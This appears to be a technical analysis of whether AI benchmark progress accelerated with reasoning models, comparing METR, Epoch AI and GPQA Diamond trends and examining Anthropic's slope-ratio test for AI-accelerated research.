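Comparing two models released within a month of each other avoids changes in the tests over time. On the same tests, DeepSeek's R1 scored clearly higher than its V3. Those tests may already have favoured reasoning, which would exaggerate the gap. The comparison also shows only that reasoning training produced a jump, not whether later progress was faster.

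### The join in METR's task suite

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* describes a suite of tasks that METR assembled from three sources. METR wrote 66 of them, called SWAA, which take people 1 to 30 seconds. Another 97 come from HCAST, a set of software tasks that take from a minute to 30 hours, and seven are eight-hour research problems from RE-Bench. The paper notes that success rates jump at the boundary between the SWAA and HCAST tasks.

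Lewis suspects that the join between SWAA's short tasks and HCAST's longer ones bends the trend. A long task is roughly a chain of short steps, so small differences in reliability should separate models more sharply on HCAST than on SWAA. He plotted the share of METR's tasks that each model completes against the model's release date, and found that progress speeds up after about 25%, roughly where the short tasks run out.

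He also shows that the join distorts individual horizons. When he changed the data so that Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded at every short task it had failed, its horizon fell by about a quarter. This happened because METR fits one curve to tasks of all lengths, and perfect scores on the short tasks made the curve steeper, so it crossed 50% at a shorter length. A measure that falls when a model does better is clearly flawed. But this shows only that the join affects the level of a horizon. To bend the trend, the effect would have to change from model to model.

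The timing gives some support to both sides. Lewis finds that each doubling of the horizon corresponds to about 6 percentage points of total score. METR's paper reports that recent models completed about half of the tasks, and it gives o3 a horizon of 110 minutes. If o3 completed half, a score of 25% is about four doublings lower, or six minutes. METR originally gave the two 2023 versions of GPT-4 horizons of 5.4 and 8.5 minutes, so the frontier reached the join, measured by score, shortly before the bend. It got there much earlier by task length, since the short tasks end at 30 seconds and GPT-4's horizon was already more than ten times that in March 2023.

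METR also calculated a trend without the short tasks. For models from 2023 to 2025, the horizon grew about 20% faster than the full suite's rate since 2019, which Lewis cites as support. However, METR's later figures for the full suite show almost the same difference, with a doubling time of 165 days since 2023 and 196 days since 2019. The two comparisons don't cover exactly the same models, but together they suggest that dropping the short tasks changes the recent rate very little. Neither comparison tests for a bend after 2023, which would require fitting a hinge to the longer tasks alone.

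Other features of a task set can change the slope. When METR applied its method to SWE-bench Verified, the horizon doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days on its own tasks for 2024 models. METR found that SWE-bench Verified's annotators had underestimated how long the easiest tasks take. That would make weaker models' horizons too short and the trend too steep.

In January 2026 METR added 73 HCAST tasks to its suite, removed 15 tasks and updated 53. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, while those of the two GPT-4 versions fell. METR concluded that the trend is "somewhat sensitive to task composition" and that the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. In a note on the limits of the measure, METR (2026) adds that the distribution isn't well defined, so reasonable ways of extending the suite could give quite different trends.

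METR's tasks could therefore have partly caused the bend. The evidence that the join in particular caused it is weaker, because frontier models' time horizons had passed the length of the short tasks at least a year earlier.

### Results from tests that didn't change

If changes in the tests produced the break, it should disappear when old and new models answer the same questions. Two published analyses come close to making this comparison, but their results conflict.

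Epoch AI found no acceleration in its WeirdML index, which uses one set of tasks throughout. Lewis calls WeirdML "somewhat a negative control" because no newer, more discriminating tests enter partway through. WeirdML's own low discrimination doesn't matter here, because on a single test a low slope stretches the gains before and after the break equally and leaves their ratio unchanged. But the result can't show whether new tests produced the break, because it also fits a real acceleration that either didn't reach WeirdML's unusual tasks or went undetected because there were so few early scores.

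Krakauer's data suggest that new tests did not produce the break. He scored 19 models on each of five tests released before 2024 (MMLU, GSM8K, MATH, HumanEval and GPQA Diamond). He combined the scores into one general factor, with almost equal weight on each test, and rescaled it from 0 for the weakest model to 100 for the strongest. GPT-4 scores 58, GPT-4o 86 and o1-preview 100. That is a gain of about 24 points a year from GPT-4 to GPT-4o and 42 points a year from GPT-4o to o1-preview.

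Progress therefore sped up on tests that nobody had designed with reasoning models in mind, which is some evidence against the view that new benchmarks produced the whole break. The evidence is weak because the faster rate comes from a single four-month step. DeepSeek's R1 also scores 100, but several of the tests were nearly saturated by then, so we can learn little from its score about what happened next.

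### Tests that would separate the two accounts

A better version of this comparison would run every model on the same large set of questions under the same conditions. The questions would vary enough in difficulty that 2023 models score well above the floor and 2026 models well below the ceiling. If the frontier still bent in 2024, newer tests couldn't be the reason. The questions should also be grouped by skill, such as recall or reasoning, because a bend in the reasoning group alone would support the narrower reading of the break.

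Retesting old models gets harder every year, as companies withdraw them. METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models on the new suite, partly because some were no longer available. Models with public weights, such as Meta's LLaMA family, remain available, but few of them set records.

Another test is to refit the ECI using only benchmarks with similar slopes, some from before 2024 and some from after. One unit of capability would then mean the same change in the odds of success on every benchmark, so more discriminating new tests couldn't bend the trend. Lewis considered refitting the index on earlier or later benchmarks but didn't, because the data are already sparse and extra noise could hide a real bend. That is a good reason to distrust a refit that shows no bend, but if a bend of about the same size remained in the smaller set, it would count strongly against his explanation based on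 discrimination.

Another suspicion is that companies train their models towards the tests they advertise. Benchmarks that developers don't report would help check this. Ho and colleagues list 15 that none of eight large developers had reported. Of the 14 whose release dates they give, 13 came out in October 2024 or later, after o1-preview. Existing scores on these tests may therefore be of little use for measuring the old trend, and someone would need to run the models of 2023 and early 2024 on them.

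Even then, the choice of questions could bias the comparison. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* notes that the makers of HellaSwag and Humanity's Last Exam filtered their questions against the best language models available at the time. This filtering lowers the scores of the models used in it, so the next generation appears to have improved more than it did. For a fair comparison across 2024, evaluators should choose questions without looking at any model's answers.

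## One set of scores under different choices

GPQA Diamond covers graduate-level biology, physics and chemistry. Epoch AI has run it on most leading models since GPT-4, so there are scores from a single evaluator from before and after the supposed break.

Using one evaluator matters because different evaluators can get different scores for the same model. Epoch AI, which usually runs each model 16 times on this test and averages the results, got 55% for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic had reported 65%. That ten-point gap equals about half a year of progress on this test. A gap that large is unusual, though. When Epoch AI compared eight developers' figures with its own, none differed significantly.

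### The scores

| Model | Release date | Score | Training compute (10²⁵ FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 13 June 2023 | 31% | 2.1 |
| Claude 2 | 11 July 2023 | 35% | 0.39 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 6 November 2023 | 42% | – |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 6 November 2023 | 28% | – |
| Claude 3 Opus | 29 February 2024 | 47% | – |
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | 49% | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 June 2024 | 54% | 2.7 |
| o1-preview | 12 September 2024 | 50% or 70% | – |
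| o1 | 17 December 2024 | 77% | – |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 82% | – |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 85% | 6.6 |

The compute column is mostly empty because Epoch AI has no estimate for most of the models. It labels the figures for Claude 2, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 as speculative.

o1-preview has two scores because Epoch's own runs disagree. The later set gives 50%, but an earlier set from Epoch AI gives 70%. The cause is unclear, and for the six models that set records before September 2024 the two sets agree to within two points. The first reasoning model was therefore either about five months behind the old trend or seven months ahead of it, measured in raw accuracy. The calculations below leave it out.

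The series also starts later than it should because Epoch AI couldn't test the original GPT-4 of March 2023 on GPQA Diamond and used the June version instead. On the ECI, the same substitution made o1's lead much smaller.

### From scores to years

The shorter baseline ends in December 2023 and contains three records: GPT-4, Claude 2 and GPT-4 Turbo. The longer one ends in August 2024 and adds Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. GPT-3.5 Turbo is in neither, because it scored below models that were already out.

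A least-squares line through the six records in the longer baseline rises 20.0 points a year and reaches 62.9% on the day OpenAI released o1. The model scored 77%, which is 14.1 points above the line. At 20.0 points a year, that is a lead of 0.7 years.

On the logit scale, the same steps apply to the transformed scores. With a guessing floor of 25%, GPT-4's score becomes ln(0.06/0.69), or −2.44, and o1's becomes ln(0.52/0.23), or 0.82. The line now rises 1.68 units a year and reaches 0.39 by o1's release. The score for o1 is 0.42 units above the line, which is only 0.25 years of progress at that rate.

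The table assumes a ceiling of 98%. The website LabIndex reports an Epoch AI estimate that about 8% of the questions may be invalid, and a model that could only guess at those would average 94% at best. But Epoch AI's *GPT-5*, a page of results for that model, lists a best score of 97% by any model on this test, so the table uses a higher ceiling.

The entries for o1, o3 and GPT-5 show how many years early each model came, with a minus sign if it came late. The standard errors column gives o1's distance from the line in standard errors, assuming that every score has an independent error of 3 points. These figures are probably a little cautious, because Epoch's published errors are 2 to 3 points and all the models answered the same questions.

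| Scale | Baseline ends | o1 | o3 | GPT-5 | o1 in standard errors | Reads as |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw accuracy | Dec 2023 | 0.2 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.4 | Continuation |
| Raw accuracy | Aug 2024 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 3.1 | Level jump that shrinks |
| Logit | Dec 2023 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | Continuation |
| Logit | Aug 2024 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 3.1 | Level jump, then the old slope |
| Logit with floor | Dec 2023 | −0.4 | −0.6 | −0.8 | −0.7 | Slope change, downward |
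| Logit with floor | Aug 2024 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 1.2 | Continuation |
| Logit with floor and ceiling | Dec 2023 | −0.4 | −0.6 | −0.8 | −0.7 | Slope change, downward |
| Logit with floor and ceiling | Aug 2024 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 1.3 | Continuation |
| Raw accuracy, adjusted for compute | Dec 2023 | – | – | – | – | No usable rate |
| Raw accuracy, adjusted for compute | Aug 2024 | – | – | 0.1 to 0.5 | – | Too few models |

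### How the rows differ

Depending on the baseline and scale, the same scores can look like a level jump, a continuation or a slowdown. No row shows a lead over the baseline that grows from o1 to o3 to GPT-5, which is how an upward slope change would appear.

That is partly because o3 and GPT-5 set no records on this test. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored 84% three weeks before o3 came out, and xAI's Grok 4 scored 87% a month before GPT-5. With those two models in place of o3 and GPT-5, the lead on the plain logit scale with the longer baseline rises from 0.8 years to 1.1 and stays there. With the floor, it stays at 0.3 years and then falls to 0.1. Unlike the ECI, this test shows little sign of a lasting speed-up, even when the series includes only models that set records.

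Moving the end of the baseline from December to August adds 0.5 to 0.6 years to o1's lead, and including the guessing floor removes about as much. For o3 and GPT-5, the floor matters slightly more than the baseline. Switching from raw accuracy to plain logits changes o1's lead by at most 0.1 years. The ceiling hardly matters, since even a ceiling of 94% would raise o1's lead on the longer baseline only from 0.25 to 0.33 years.

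The shorter baseline can't support any of the conclusions drawn from it. It spans less than five months, and extending it to o1's release predicts a raw accuracy of 71% with a standard error of 14 points. Any score from the high fifties to the mid-eighties would have been unsurprising. The "slowdown" in two of the rows is only 0.7 standard errors from zero.

On the longer baseline, the forecast error is about 4.5 points, and the verdict depends on whether the calculation includes the floor. o1 is three standard errors above the line without the floor and just over one with it. The floor belongs in the calculation, but including it gives great weight to GPT-4's score of 31%, which is only two standard errors above guessing. If that score were three points higher, o1's lead would be 0.4 years, and if it were three points lower, the lead would be 0.1 years.

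When scores are adjusted for the floor, GPT-4 is only 8% of the way from guessing to a perfect score, so the rule that drops scores below 10% or above 90% excludes it. Without GPT-4, o1's lead rises to about 0.5 years, or 1.9 standard errors. The most defensible reading of this test is therefore that o1 came three to six months early, which would be a small level jump, though the scores can't rule out that the earlier trend simply continued.

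The starting model can matter more than any choice in the table. An analyst who wants a longer history might give GPT-3.5 Turbo's 28% score the date of the original GPT-3.5, which Epoch AI lists as March 2022. On the baseline ending in December 2023, that would increase o1's lead in raw accuracy from 0.2 years to 4.6 years. With the floor, o1 would go from 0.4 years late to 1.1 years early. The extra point isn't legitimate, because Epoch tested a November 2023 version, whose score is within about one standard error of guessing. On a chart, though, it would look like a harmless way to fill in the early years.

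The missing March 2023 GPT-4 has an effect in the same direction. If it had scored 31%, the same as the June version, o1's raw lead on the longer baseline would be 0.9 years instead of 0.7. Any higher score would increase the lead further, because the old trend would look flatter.

### Against compute

o1 and o3 can't go on a compute chart without an estimate of their training compute. GPT-5 can, though only roughly. Epoch AI found that accuracy on GPQA Diamond rises by about 12 points for every tenfold increase in training compute, among models above 10²⁴ FLOP.

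From GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compute rose from 2.1 to 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which should have added 1.3 points, but the score rose by 23. From Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5, compute should have added 4.7 points, but the score rose by 31. After subtracting the expected gains, progress was 21 points a year over the first interval and 23 over the second. On these figures, GPT-5 came only 0.1 years early.

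Most of the improvement on this test therefore came from something other than larger training runs, both before and after reasoning models arrived. But the comparison between the two periods is fragile. Including Claude 2, which used about a fifth of GPT-4's compute, lowers the earlier rate and raises GPT-5's lead to 0.5 years. If GPT-5's compute estimate is off by a factor of three, its lead would also shift by about 0.3 years. On the shorter baseline, only GPT-4 and Claude 2 have compute estimates, and they came out four weeks apart, which is too close together to give a usable rate.

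### A comparison that survives every choice

The non-reasoning GPT-4.5 came out ten weeks after o1 and scored 69%. On the longer baseline, it was 0.1 years early in raw accuracy and 0.2 years late with the floor. Changing the method shifts both models in the same direction. In all eight rows that use release dates alone, o1's lead is 0.4 to 0.7 years greater than GPT-4.5's.

DeepSeek's V3 and R1 show a similar gap, scoring 57% and 72% in Epoch AI's data despite using nearly the same amount of training compute.

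Reasoning training clearly raised scores on GPQA Diamond, even if the record scores barely departed from their old trend. Both can be true because, without reasoning models, the record might have fallen below that trend, as GPT-4.5 did once the scale included the floor.

### Mathematics

MATH Level 5 contains the hardest problems from an older set of competition questions. Models have to write out an answer instead of choosing one, so guessing rarely works. In Epoch AI's earlier runs, the record rose from 21% for GPT-4 to 36% for GPT-4 Turbo and 48% for GPT-4o. o1-mini then scored 81%. The cells for o1, o3 and GPT-5 are empty because those runs ended before the models came out.

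A line through the three earlier records puts o1-mini 0.8 years early in both raw accuracy and logits. The two scales agree because the earlier scores were well away from both ends of the range. Ending the baseline in December 2023 leaves two models and lowers the lead to 0.3 years in raw accuracy and 0.2 in logits. On the longer baseline, o1-mini was at most 0.2 years early on GPQA Diamond, so it made a much larger jump in mathematics than in science.

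Some of that difference may not reflect a general gain in mathematical skill. Epoch AI warns that developers have trained many models on mathematical material that may overlap with this test. Gemini 1.5 Pro, which isn't a reasoning model, also came about 0.3 years early on MATH Level 5 in September 2024.

Epoch AI's *OTIS Mock AIME 2024-2025* describes a newer test of 45 problems with whole-number answers from 0 to 999, so its guessing floor is also close to zero. The test can't be used with a baseline ending in 2023, because the earliest version of GPT-4 for which Epoch AI could find a score on it dates from April 2024.

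On FrontierMath, the earlier scores were so close to zero that this floor determines the result. In Epoch AI's data, the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 1%, the October version scores 2%, and o1 scores 9%. The two Sonnet scores imply a rate of about 3 points a year, which puts o1 ahead of the trend by 2.2 years. In logits, the lead is 0.6 years.

Neither figure means much, because Epoch's table rounds scores to whole percentages. The 1% and 2% could be 1.4% and 1.6%, or 0.5% and 2.5%. In raw accuracy, o1 would be more than twelve years early with the first pair and about one year early with the second. On a test like this, an analyst can fairly report that o1 solved problems earlier models could not, but not how many years early it came.

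### Coding

Aider Polyglot is a set of difficult programming problems. Epoch AI takes the scores from an outside leaderboard. The earliest model in the series is GPT-4o mini, from July 2024, so the cell for a baseline ending in December 2023 is empty.

A baseline ending in August 2024 is possible but makes no sense, because its trend is only the difference between a small model and a large one. It contains GPT-4o mini, which scored 3.6%, and the August version of GPT-4o, which was released 19 days later and scored 23.1%. The line through their scores rises about 375 points a year, and o1 reached its score of 61.7% three months later than that line predicts.

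The later scores are still useful for comparing individual models. o1-mini scored 32.9% in September 2024, the October version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 51.6%, and o1 scored 61.7%. The larger increase, nearly 19 points in under six weeks, came with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which doesn't use a long chain of reasoning. From V3 to R1, the score rose by 8.5 points, compared with 15 on GPQA Diamond. Reasoning training may have helped less on this kind of programming, or other improvements may have arrived at the same time. Without scores from 2023, nobody can tell whether scores were already rising this fast.

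### A reporting checklist

- Name the evaluator and use one evaluator's scores throughout. If its own runs disagree, as they do for o1-preview, give both scores.
- List every model in the baseline, with the release date of the version tested. Say which important models are missing, such as the March 2023 GPT-4.
- Give the result for at least two baseline end dates, along with the forecast error for each. Don't draw a conclusion from a window as short as five months.
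- Include the guessing floor on a multiple-choice test, and show the result without it as well. Check how much the answer changes when you remove the lowest score.
- Set any ceiling above the best score that a model has achieved.
- Report the gap in points or logits next to the number of years. If the old scores were within a few points of the floor, leave out the years.
- Follow the records for at least two models after the first surprising one before calling the change a jump or a new slope.
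- Compare the reasoning model with a non-reasoning model from the same months. On GPQA Diamond, that comparison was much steadier than either model's distance from the trend.
- Leave a cell empty if the score or compute estimate doesn't exist, and give the reason.

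## Testing the verdict on later models

Everyone who fitted a curve to the 2024 and 2025 scores had already seen them. Scores from 2026 give a better check, because no one could have chosen a curve to suit them. Statisticians call this an out-of-sample test.

The old trend failed such a test quickly. Ho and colleagues made a forecast from data up to September 2024, and the next year's scores were above it. The scores that Epoch AI downloaded in September 2026 show the same thing. A least-squares line through the five records from GPT-4 to the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet rises 2.3 points a year and reaches 131 in August 2025, when GPT-5 scored 150. That line is too flat because it starts at GPT-4. Starting from GPT-3.5's score on the day before GPT-4 came out gives a rate of 8.9 points a year, but even that would have reached only 140 by then.

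It is harder to tell a one-time jump from a lasting change of pace. The 17 records to the end of 2025 fitted both about equally well, but the two curves soon separate:

| Hypothesis | June 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Non-reasoning trend continues | 144 | 147 |
| Level jump, then the old slope | 156 | 160 |
| Lasting slope change in April 2024 | 163 | 170 |
| Actual record | 162.5 | 174 |

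In June the record was within a point of the slope-change forecast and more than 6 points above the level-jump forecast, so a single jump followed by a return to the old pace no longer fits. Smooth acceleration still fits, because the quadratic curve fitted to the same 17 records gains about 17 points in its first forecast year and the hinge gains 15.5, a difference smaller than the error in most single scores.

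### Epoch's line and the models of 2026

Epoch AI's line for reasoning models, which rises 14 points a year, gives 162.0 for 9 June 2026. Claude Fable 5 came out that day and scored 162.5. Fable 5 is one of the 13 models that Epoch AI used to fit the line, so the close match is not an independent test of it.

A fairer test uses only the nine reasoning models that set records before 2026. A least-squares line through them rises 13.1 points a year and gives these forecasts:

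| Model | Release date | Forecast | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 February 2026 | 156.2 | 156.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 March 2026 | 157.2 | 158.6 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April 2026 | 159.0 | 161.7 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | 160.7 | 162.5 |

The largest miss, for GPT-5.5 Pro, is about 1.9 standard errors, close to the edge of a 90% interval. No score fell noticeably short, so the faster pace lasted at least until June 2026. The test isn't perfectly clean, because results from 2026 have slightly changed the scores of the 2025 models.

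Claude Opus 5 scored 161.6 on 24 July, below Epoch AI's line at 163.7 but inside the 90% band of 160.5 to 168.9. However, the band applies only to the next model to set a record, and Opus 5 didn't set one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 also describes it as no more capable overall than Fable 5. Models that miss the record will usually fall below a line fitted to records, so this comparison is weak evidence either way.

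The lack of a new record was more informative. No model in the September data beat Fable 5, and by 1 September the line was 2.7 points above the record, which an analyst might have called a slowdown. Lee then reported a score of 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. The line rises from 165 to 166 over September, and Epoch AI had fitted it before Astra entered the data, so this is the cleanest success among the 2026 forecasts.

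### Autumn scores on a changing scale

The newest scores are harder to use because the scale has changed. Lee gave Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164. In Epoch AI's newsletter of 23 October, Mantell and Stewart gave the same model 166, level with Google's new Gemini 4 Argon and just behind GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. In November, Epoch AI also switched to the Bayesian fit described in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*.

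Fable 5.2 then set a record of 174 in November. (Epoch AI's pages for individual models list the best score as 173.) In mid-November, the September line was at 168, with a 90% band from 164.5 to 174. Taken at face value, the record put Fable 5.2 at the top of the band and about five months ahead of the trend.

Part of that lead comes from the change of scale. The later scores below are rounded figures from Epoch AI's pages *o1*, *GPT-5.2* and *Claude Opus 4.7*.

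| Model | September 2026 data | Later page |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 142.7 | 141 |
| GPT-5 (fixed) | 150 | 150 |
| GPT-5.2 | 153.3 | 155 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 155.9 | 157 |

The measured pace between o1 and Opus 4.7 rose from 10 points a year to 12, although neither model changed. Opus 4.7's lead over GPT-5 grew by about 18%. If the whole upper part of the scale stretched that much, the September line would reach about 171 in mid-November, and Fable 5.2's lead over the line would shrink from 6 points to 3. Because the later scores are rounded, the smaller lead could be anywhere from 1 to 4 points.

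The autumn scores therefore show no sign of a slowdown, and they aren't yet good evidence of another acceleration. They are also weak evidence of how useful the models are at work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

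### Anthropic's slope ratio

Anthropic has used a break test of this kind in a safety decision. Its Responsible Scaling Policy sets out which capabilities call for stronger precautions, and one threshold is AI systems speeding up AI research so much that about two years of progress happen in one. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic announced in April 2026 but didn't release to the public, applies the test to that threshold.

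Anthropic built its own version of the ECI, called the AECI, from about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. The company keeps only the Anthropic models that set a company record, picks a breakpoint, and divides the slope after it by the slope before it. It uses this ratio to rule out danger, reasoning that AI can't have sped up progress if progress hasn't sped up. If progress has sped up, someone needs to investigate the cause.

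For Mythos Preview, the ratio came out between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on which of the three previous models served as the breakpoint. Almost the whole range can come from a single point. AI Impacts' formula for a steeper slope, D = (k − 1)Δ, can be turned around to give the ratio:

$$k = 1 + \frac{D}{\Delta}$$

D is how many years early the last model came, and Δ is the time between the breakpoint and that model. The line through Anthropic's earlier records rises 13.6 AECI points a year, and Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above it, so D is 0.43 years, or about five months. Claude Opus 4.6 came out 61 days before Mythos Preview was announced, and a breakpoint there gives a ratio of 3.6. Claude Opus 4.5 came out 134 days before the announcement, and a breakpoint there gives 2.2. Anthropic's own fits, which also use the models in between, gave 4.3 and 1.86 for the same two breakpoints.

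A five-month lead can look like a modest speed-up or a fourfold one, depending on how recently the company released its previous model, so the same lead can fall on either side of a threshold of 2. The lead in months is the better summary because it doesn't depend on that earlier release. Ho and colleagues' simulations showed how often a slope-ratio test gives false alarms.

The lead itself is uncertain because Anthropic found most of its benchmarks too easy for Mythos Preview, which leaves few tests to place it on the scale. Anthropic refitted the index 100 times on random subsets of the benchmarks and got large error bars. It also repeated the analysis for each earlier release, using only the data available at the time, to see whether every new model looks like a break when it is released. This check is sensible because the newest model always has the fewest suitable tests. Anthropic concluded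 that the trend bent upward, but that the size of the bend varied a lot with the data and method.

### Why Anthropic credited human research

Anthropic then gave four reasons for thinking that AI had not caused the bend. The most direct was that it had traced the gains to particular advances by its researchers, who said in interviews that the AI models of the time had not helped them significantly. Outsiders can't check this because Anthropic keeps the details secret, though it gave external reviewers more information.

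Another reason was that the bend reflects work done before Mythos Preview existed, so any AI help came from earlier models. This timing also limits the test, because a slope ratio can show a model's effect on research only after the company has built the next models, and by then the precautions would be late.

Anthropic also surveyed its technical staff, who estimated on average that Mythos Preview had raised their productivity about fourfold. The company estimated that doubling the pace of progress would take a boost roughly ten times as large, because research also needs computing power. If progress grows as a fixed power of productivity, that estimate implies an exponent of about 0.19, so a fourfold boost makes progress 1.3 times as fast. The argument depends on this exponent, which nobody has measured well. If it were 0.5, the same boost would double the pace.

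Finally, staff made several early claims that Mythos Preview had produced a major research contribution on its own. When Anthropic followed up, it found that the contributions were real but smaller than they had seemed, or that they followed an approach a person had specified.

Anthropic gave most weight to its experience of using Mythos Preview every day, rather than to the index. In that use, the model didn't seem close to replacing the company's researchers, especially senior ones. Anthropic concluded that the model hadn't crossed the threshold, but with less confidence than for any earlier model.

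### One point above the line

Mythos Preview's high score could reflect a steeper trend, a one-time jump in level, or a set of tests that happened to favor it, and only later models' scores can show which.

Claude Opus 4.7 came out nine days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. It scored about 1 AECI point above the earlier trend line, well within the error, while Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above it. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, the blogger thezvi takes this as a sign that Mythos Preview was above trend because it was larger. In that case, the 5.8 points are mostly a one-time jump from moving to a larger class of model, and Anthropic's methods were improving at their usual rate.

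That reading is plausible, but we can't confirm it from Opus 4.7. Opus 4.7 came out too soon to benefit much from any research that Mythos Preview had sped up. It also scored below Mythos Preview, so it didn't set a company record and doesn't enter the slope ratio. The same is true of Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic (2026) describes as not advancing the frontier beyond Mythos Preview.

Fable 5 is a better test, and the public ECI includes it. From Claude Opus 4 to Opus 4.6, Anthropic's public models gained 16.9 points a year. Extending that rate to June 2026 gives 160.7. Fable 5 scored 1.8 points higher, which put it a little over a month ahead of that trend. Mythos Preview was five months ahead, so the Fable 5 result is much smaller and doesn't suggest that Anthropic's pace had doubled by June 2026. The comparison is rough because its baseline uses only two models and it relies on a different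 index.

### A company's trend and the industry's

A model can be far above its own company's trend without being unusual for the industry. Mythos Preview has no score in the September ECI data, but its lead of about 4.5 AECI points over Opus 4.7 allows a rough estimate. If an AECI point is worth about as much as an ECI point, Mythos Preview would have scored about 160.4. This is uncertain because Anthropic warns against direct comparisons. A score of 160.4 would have been a record on 7 April, but only about a point above Epoch AI's trend line. Anthropic's earlier models had scored below that line, so much of the bend in its own series may have been Anthropic catching up with the industry.

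Google DeepMind also had a model that stood out from the company's own history but fit the industry's. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, the company reported in October 2026 that its internal index had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above that trend, and Google DeepMind attributed the higher score to more compute and organizational investment. On the public ECI, Argon's score of 166 was at or slightly below Epoch AI's trend line for October.

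Each company chose its own tests, so the two internal indexes aren't enough to conclude that Anthropic sped up and Google DeepMind didn't. Anthropic found that its choice of benchmarks was the largest source of uncertainty in its result, and outsiders can't refit either index on the other company's tests.

### A larger jump in cybersecurity

Mythos Preview stands out more in cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model can exploit known weaknesses in software. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the linear trend since early 2025 (90% interval: 3 to 13 months). OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released two weeks later, was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months), even though it was about 1.5 points below the trend line on the general ECI. A general index can therefore miss a large advance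 in one field, because it averages that field with many others.

Some people had found Mythos Preview no better than GPT-5.5 on cybersecurity tests, for two reasons. Some of the tests used an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, instead of the stronger version that Anthropic gave to partners in April. Many of the tests were also nearly saturated. Newer tests such as ExploitGym, which asks models to take control of programs with known flaws, showed that Mythos Preview was ahead. ExploitGym's makers estimated that only 60–70% of the flaws allow this, so Epoch AI set the ceiling on scores at 65%. The results hardly changed with any ceiling of 50% or more.

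The same article shows that a series can jump for reasons other than capability. Across 21 organizations, the number of serious software vulnerabilities reported in May 2026 was 262% above its 2025 level. The rise coincided with Anthropic giving these organizations access to Mythos Preview, but Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in usage credits for the search. Spending more on older models might have found many of the same flaws. The count doesn't show how much of the rise came from a better model rather than a bigger budget, whereas the benchmarks at least give every model the same tasks.

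### Models missing from the public series

Anthropic began using an early version of Mythos Preview internally on 24 February 2026 and never released the model to the general public. The company's newest public model in April was therefore weaker than one it already had (Axios, *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos*, 2026).

A constant delay between building models and releasing them doesn't affect the slope of the public record. The whole line just moves to the right. A changing delay does. If the best internal models improve at r points a year, and the delay grows by g years each year, the public record rises at

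$$r\,(1-g)$$

Suppose developers improve their models by 14 points a year while the delay grows from one month to four over one year. Then g is 0.25, and the public record rises only 10.5 points. If the delay shrinks back to one month the following year, the record rises 17.5 points. The public record would show a slowdown and then an acceleration, even though the pace of research stayed constant.

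Unreleased models are hard to date consistently with the others on the chart. Dating Mythos Preview by its first internal use, 42 days before the announcement, would add about 1.6 points to its lead over Anthropic's trend line. But that line uses announcement dates, so the earlier models would also need dates of first internal use, which companies rarely publish.

Partial releases further complicate the choice of which models to count. In June 2026, Anthropic released one new model in two forms. Fable 5, for general use, has safeguards that block work in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos 5, for a few trusted partners, has the relevant safeguards lifted. Fable 5's scores in those fields could therefore understate the underlying model's capability. For a trend in public capability, Fable 5 is the right entry, dated June 2026. To measure the pace of research, an analyst would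 want Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview, both scored on the same public tests as other models and dated by when Anthropic first had them.
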